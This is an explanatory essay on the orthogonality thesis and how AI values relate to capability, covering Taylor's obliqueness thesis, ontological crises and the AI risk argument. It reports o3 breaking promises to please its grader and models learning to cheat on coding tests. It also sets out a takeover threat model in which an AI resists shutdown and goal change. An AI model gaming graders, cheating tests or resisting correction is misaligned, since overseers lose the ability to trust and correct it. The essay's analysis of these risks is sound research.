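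Better evidence against the strong form would be a powerful design that suits only some goals. Arbital mentions AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent whose goals can concern only its own sensory input, such as a reward signal, so it would be hard to give it the goal of creating large diamonds. In comments on the article, the researcher Paul Christiano suggests that the most efficient practical designs might have a similar bias, and that redirecting them towards the outside world might take a constant share of their resources. He thinks this is more likely to rule out human values than the goal of making paperclips, so a failure of the strong form could be bad for humans.

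Whether someone can swap a running agent's goal depends on the agent. An engineer can swap the goal of a planner that has a separate reward table, and a shortage of sodium had a similar effect on rats that had only ever found a salty taste unpleasant. Researchers could redirect a maze-solving network, but perhaps only by giving it false information about where the cheese was. In language models, the edits that come closest to swapping a goal have small effects, or may have changed an estimate of success rather than a goal.

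The evidence counts against the claim that training generally produces goals independent of ability. OpenAI's o3 became more sensitive to its grader's preferences during capability training. But reinforcement learning on maths often changed models' willingness to help with harmful requests only slightly, so the strength of the link between goals and ability varies with the training.

Goals can be independent of ability in Bostrom's sense and still be correlated with it. Suppose that 20 of 100 unskilled locksmiths burgle houses and only 5 of 100 skilled ones do. All four combinations of skill and honesty exist, as Bostrom's thesis requires, but a skilled locksmith is a quarter as likely to be a burglar as an unskilled one. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept this distinction in *Orthogonality*, part of the online material for their book on superintelligence. They write that any method of growing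 AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others, and that this is separate from the thesis.

### Values that shift without converging

Jessica Taylor rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and the opposite idea that all agents come to want the same things as they become more intelligent. Her *obliqueness thesis* is that values change with intelligence but do not fully converge. She denies that minds divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that stay fixed. Part of her case rests on the trade-off between probabilities and utilities, which concerns what we can infer from behaviour. Her other main premises would apply even if we could read an agent's internal states.

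Real agents can't reason perfectly, because calculating the exact expected utility of every option in a complex world would take far more computing power than any agent has. Simple agents therefore have rough and often inconsistent preferences. More intelligent agents can make theirs more consistent, and they have a reason to. Someone who prefers flat B to A, C to B and A to C might pay £1 for each swap and end up back in flat A, £3 poorer. If intelligence tends to remove such circular preferences, some preferences are less likely in highly intelligent agents.

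Taylor models a limited reasoner with *logical induction*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them. Its probabilities become more consistent the longer it runs. If no proof can settle a statement, the statement's probability can end up almost anywhere, provided it fits with the other probabilities. Taylor thinks values may behave the same way, so that reflection changes them without leading every agent to the same values.

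However, the orthogonality thesis concerns what an agent prefers, not whether its preferences are consistent. A collector who ranks paperclips above staples and staples above pins has no circular preferences to correct. A reply on Arbital adds that arguments that depend on the thesis still work if we consider only agents without circular preferences. Bostrom also doubts that intelligence always removes inconsistency, since an agent that never meets anyone who would exploit it loses little by staying inconsistent. Values also may not resemble unprovable statements, since a programmer can give paperclips a fixed score that no further calculation will revise.

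Taylor's second premise is that thinking reveals symmetries. People who think hard about ethics often notice that two cases they treat differently are alike in every way that seems important, and they change their values to match. Bostrom discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's extreme example of a man who dislikes pain as most people do, but never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. If he thought about how little distinguishes Tuesdays from other days, we might expect him to stop treating them differently.

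Bostrom answers that the man could be excellent at predicting and planning and still not care about Tuesdays. If he does start to care, perhaps he always wanted to treat like cases alike and has now applied that wish properly, in which case his deepest value stayed the same. Or perhaps reflection gave him a new value. Taylor doubts that the first explanation can cover every such change. As evidence, she notes that certain surprising ethical conclusions are more popular among people who have thought about them, but those people may have found the conclusions attractive to begin with.

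### An agent that learns there are no souls

Taylor's third premise is that learning changes the concepts in which an agent expresses its goals. This can cause what de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an "ontological crisis". An agent's ontology is the set of things that its world model contains, and a crisis occurs when the agent adopts a better model that lacks the things it wanted. *Ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild her goals to fit her new view of the world.

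Suppose an agent wants to protect souls. In its world model, every living person has one soul, which leaves the body at death. The agent scores each outcome by the number of souls that are safe. It then learns enough neuroscience to replace this model with one that contains bodies, brains and brain activity, but no souls. The agent could respond to this change in several ways.

The agent could keep its scoring rule unchanged. Since no outcome contains souls, every outcome would score zero, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one action to another. If it also wants to collect stamps, that desire alone would determine what it does.

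If the agent is less than certain that souls don't exist, it will behave very differently. Suppose it leaves a 1 per cent chance that they exist, and must choose between an action that would protect 100 souls if they do and one that would protect 10. The expected scores are 0.01 × 100 = 1 and 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The agent makes the same choice as before, because the 99 per cent chance that souls don't exist adds zero to both scores.

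The agent could also decide that souls were minds all along, and protect minds. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends this kind of answer. It imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair and stop caring about warmth because it isn't real, or conclude that it is real and consists of moving particles. The article favours the second response but concedes that both are consistent, since people who had settled on either one would have no wish to change. A confused agent therefore can't choose between them from a desire for consistency alone.

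Heat has an exact counterpart in the new physics, but souls have at best a rough one in neuroscience. In the old model, a person either had a soul or did not, and we can assume that animals had none. In the new model, brain activity comes in degrees and many animals have it. After adopting the new model, one agent might protect only people, while another might protect every creature that can feel. A third might decide that memories and personality are what matter, and protect digital copies of people too.

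De Blanc tried to make the translation automatic. His method maps each state of the new model to one or more states of the old one, then gives the new state the score of the old states it maps to. It also maps old states to new ones. He chose both maps so that either model could replace the other as accurately as possible when predicting the results of actions and the agent's observations.

He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see when it is at either end but can't tell the two middle positions apart. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best maps from ten runs of the program matched the old ends to the new ends, so the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end. But the new middle position had no clear counterpart. It mapped to the old second position with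 probability 0.503 and to the third with probability 0.496.

If the agent had wanted to stand in the old third position, the same map would give the new fourth position a score of 1 and the new middle position a score of about 0.5. The agent would then place about half as much value on a position that did not exist in its old model. A similar map for souls might match a healthy adult to "has a soul", a corpse to "has no soul", and someone in a permanent coma to each with probability one half. The agent would then care half as much about the coma patient as about the healthy adult. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and impractical for large models.

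John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* is about one agent trying to help another. People infer most of what they value rather than observing it directly, as when they infer from a friend's smile that she is happy. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe falsely that they are. The *pointers problem* is to work out what in the real world, if anything, corresponds to the things in a person's world model.

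Suppose a machine tries to help a woman who wants to protect souls, and its science is better than hers. If it adopts her world model, it will make bad predictions. If it uses its own, her goal may not refer to anything. If it tries only to make her believe that souls are safe, it can lie to her. Wentworth thinks that some concepts, such as *tree*, pick out patterns that any good predictor would notice, so a machine could work out what she means by them. There is probably no such pattern for *ghost*, and *soul* may be an intermediate case.

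The example supports Taylor's claim that knowledge can change what an agent acts for. It does not support convergence, because two agents could start with the same goal, learn the same facts and end up with different goals. A defender of the strong form could treat the rule for translating goals as part of the agent's values, so that its values stay the same and only their expression changes. This works if the designers wrote such a rule, but a person or a trained network that has never faced the problem may have no settled rule. *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) suggests that having no settled rule helps people get through changes of worldview that a rigid goal would not survive.

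Even if Taylor is right on every point, the practical consequences may be small. Wei Dai, a reader, replied that aligning AI with human values seems as important as ever if superintelligences can end up with different values, only some of which match ours. He also said that earlier alignment proposals had already recognised similar complications. Taylor thinks that anyone who wants to influence the far future will have to accept some of the changes in values that come with greater intelligence, though she doesn't claim that a superintelligence would be good.

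### Whether a superintelligence would question its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises but think the conclusion does not follow, because the premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The first requires *general intelligence*, meaning abilities like a person's but greater, and the second requires *instrumental intelligence*, meaning skill at achieving whatever goal one has.

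They also don't think the argument works if it uses only one sense of "intelligence". People have general intelligence and sometimes revise their goals on reflection, so a machine with more of it should be able to do the same. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might be like a chess program, which plays superbly but has no information about the world beyond the board.

Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligence could think about its goals, but it would need a standard to judge them by, and that standard would be its current goal. A machine that wants paperclips and wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead will ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and will usually keep its goal. Arbital makes the same point with a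 pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it because he does not want people to die.

Häggström allows for exceptions in which an agent has reason to change its goals. Suppose a powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a weaker, paperclip-maximizing machine adopts the powerful machine's goal, and offers a permanent heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips in return. Changing goals would then lead to the most paperclips. Bostrom adds that an agent might change its goals to become a partner that others can trust, or to free the storage used by a part of them that will almost never matter.

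Müller and Cannon also ask why a superintelligence built to win at Go should be able to realise that killing everyone would improve its chances, but not that killing everyone is bad. Häggström answers that it could consider both ideas. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", the claim that killing everyone is bad is false when the number of wins stays the same, and a more intelligent machine is less likely to believe a false claim.

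This defence works for an agent that has a definite goal and consults it before changing. The doorway agent with one stored rule has no goal to consult, and the models that learned to cheat on coding tests had no chance to decide beforehand whether that change would serve their goals. Häggström's argument therefore gives a reason why a highly intelligent agent could keep a strange goal, but no reason to expect agents to keep their goals while someone else is training them.

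Heylighen argues that intelligence needs values to pick out what is relevant. Living things acquired many ways of doing this at different times, and he thinks no single utility function could replace them. If he is right, an agent with a single goal is a poor model of any evolved mind. But a chess program also has to select what is relevant, and it selects moves that help it win. The need for relevance therefore suggests that an intelligent agent must have some values, but it doesn't show that those values must be humane.

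### Whether moral facts would motivate it

Moral realists, who think that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone believes, can also object that a superintelligence would have to discover difficult truths in mathematics, so perhaps it would discover moral truths too. If a fully rational agent can't know that suffering is bad without caring about it, a fully rational superintelligence would then care about suffering.

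Bostrom replies that his thesis could be true even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them. An agent might be highly intelligent in his sense but lack some other ability that full moral understanding requires.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Orthogonality* that understanding morality would not be enough to make a mind act morally. They imagine someone who has to make and sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family, and who would not stop just because cubes are boring. Another mind could do the same calculations and act on them directly, with no family to feed. It might get full marks in an ethics exam, but its answers would affect its actions only if they helped it make cubes.

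If imagining a brilliant mind that wants cubes shows that such a mind is possible, the same reasoning might seem to show that a brilliant mind could believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital answers that a mind that wants cubes can know as much science as we do, but that we have no similar reason to think a mind could believe false arithmetic without being at a disadvantage.

Experiments can't settle whether moral facts exist or would motivate a perfectly rational agent, but they can show whether a system acts on what it knows about other people's wishes. For example, the late checkpoint of o3 usually broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, although it had learned that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. Häggström leaves moral realism partly open but still thinks the risk argument deserves to be taken seriously.

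### Whether competition favours some goals

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence does not lead to human morality, but argues that agents with narrow goals would tend to lose to agents that value intelligence for its own sake. A machine that wants paperclips has to work out what counts as a paperclip each time its understanding of physics improves. It also has to turn down changes that would make it more effective but less devoted to paperclips. An agent that wants to become more intelligent has neither problem, so the author expects competition to favour that goal.

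The standard reply is that a paperclip-maker can do whatever its rival does. It can study physics and acquire computing power because both will lead to more paperclips later. The author agrees but thinks the paperclip-maker still has the burden of keeping a narrow goal. How much this matters depends on the size of the burden, which the author does not estimate.

A simple model from Christiano's comments on Arbital illustrates how much a productivity handicap might matter. Two projects compete to take over the world, and the more productive one wins. Each project's productivity varies at random, typically by a factor of two. A project with a 5 per cent handicap then wins about 48 per cent of the time. On the same assumptions, a project half as productive on average would win about 24 per cent of the time, and one a tenth as productive would win about 1 per cent of the time. Christiano notes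 that the disadvantage would grow with more competitors, or if luck averaged out over a longer contest.

The selection argument also depends on competition continuing. A machine with a narrow goal might get far enough ahead to eliminate its rivals, which the author considers the strongest objection. The author replies that staying dominant would require ever more intelligence. One reader doubted that competition favours intelligence in the first place, since ants are enormously successful. Huge numbers of simple programs that copy themselves quickly might defeat a few very intelligent ones.

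If increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets while their concepts changed, the author would count that as evidence against the essay. Existing experiments barely test this. In the experiments described so far, the values that language models express changed because developers trained the models further, not because the models reflected on their goals or competed with others. The author acknowledges that even if the essay is right, an agent that wants only to become more intelligent has no reason to look after people.

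### The risk argument with only the weak form

The weak form of the thesis can't support the risk argument by itself. It implies that a dangerous superintelligence is possible, but the chance that anyone will build one could be anything from one in a million to 99 per cent. A fuller version of the argument has six steps.

1. Some possible agents are highly capable and have goals that conflict with human survival.
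2. Developers may build agents that are this capable.
3. Training may give such an agent goals that its developers did not intend, including goals of this dangerous kind.
4. Becoming more capable would not reliably correct those goals.
5. The agent would have reasons to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off or changing its goals.
6. People might be unable to stop it.

If all six premises are true, superintelligent AI poses a risk to human survival, though the argument does not establish how large that risk is. Entanglement between values and capabilities does not affect whether dangerous agents are possible. Whether developers can build a superintelligent agent, and whether people could stop it, depend mainly on technology and institutions.

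Entanglement makes it harder to predict which goals training will produce, because teaching a model a skill can change its values. But similar links can also help developers. When OpenAI rewarded honesty and other good traits in conversations about health, the model's behaviour improved on tests unrelated to health.

Entanglement could weaken the argument most if greater capability corrected bad goals. Capability would have to improve values, and keep doing so in systems far more capable than any researchers have tested. Taylor's account does not predict this, and in the selection argument values shift towards intelligence rather than human welfare. The evidence from language models is mixed. More capable models expressed a stronger aversion to coercive power when asked to choose between outcomes, but o3 became more inclined to please its grader as training continued.

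Bostrom calls the step about resources *instrumental convergence*. Almost any final goal is easier to achieve if the agent has more resources, keeps running and keeps the same goal. Even an agent that wants only 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep checking that it had made them, if it gave up nothing to get those resources. Heylighen objects that AI does not value survival, because it did not evolve to keep itself alive as organisms did. But Bostrom's argument only requires an agent to recognize that it can't make paperclips if someone switches it off, not to value survival for its own sake.

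Instrumental convergence assumes an agent that plans and pursues its goals fairly consistently. It applies less well to an agent that runs on habits, like the one that stores only *go left*, or to one whose actions become more erratic the longer it works. If training merges goals and skills into such habits, instrumental convergence is a weaker step in the argument. But if a highly capable system has to plan for many goals, as the theorems about world models suggest, the argument may still apply to it.

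Entanglement between values and capabilities does not by itself imply that a capable model will have good values or bad ones. Suppose two companies train the same model to write code. One uses sound tests and its model becomes slightly more honest, while the other uses tests that reward cheating and its model becomes much less honest. Learning to code has changed the values of both models, but someone who knew only that could not tell which one to trust.
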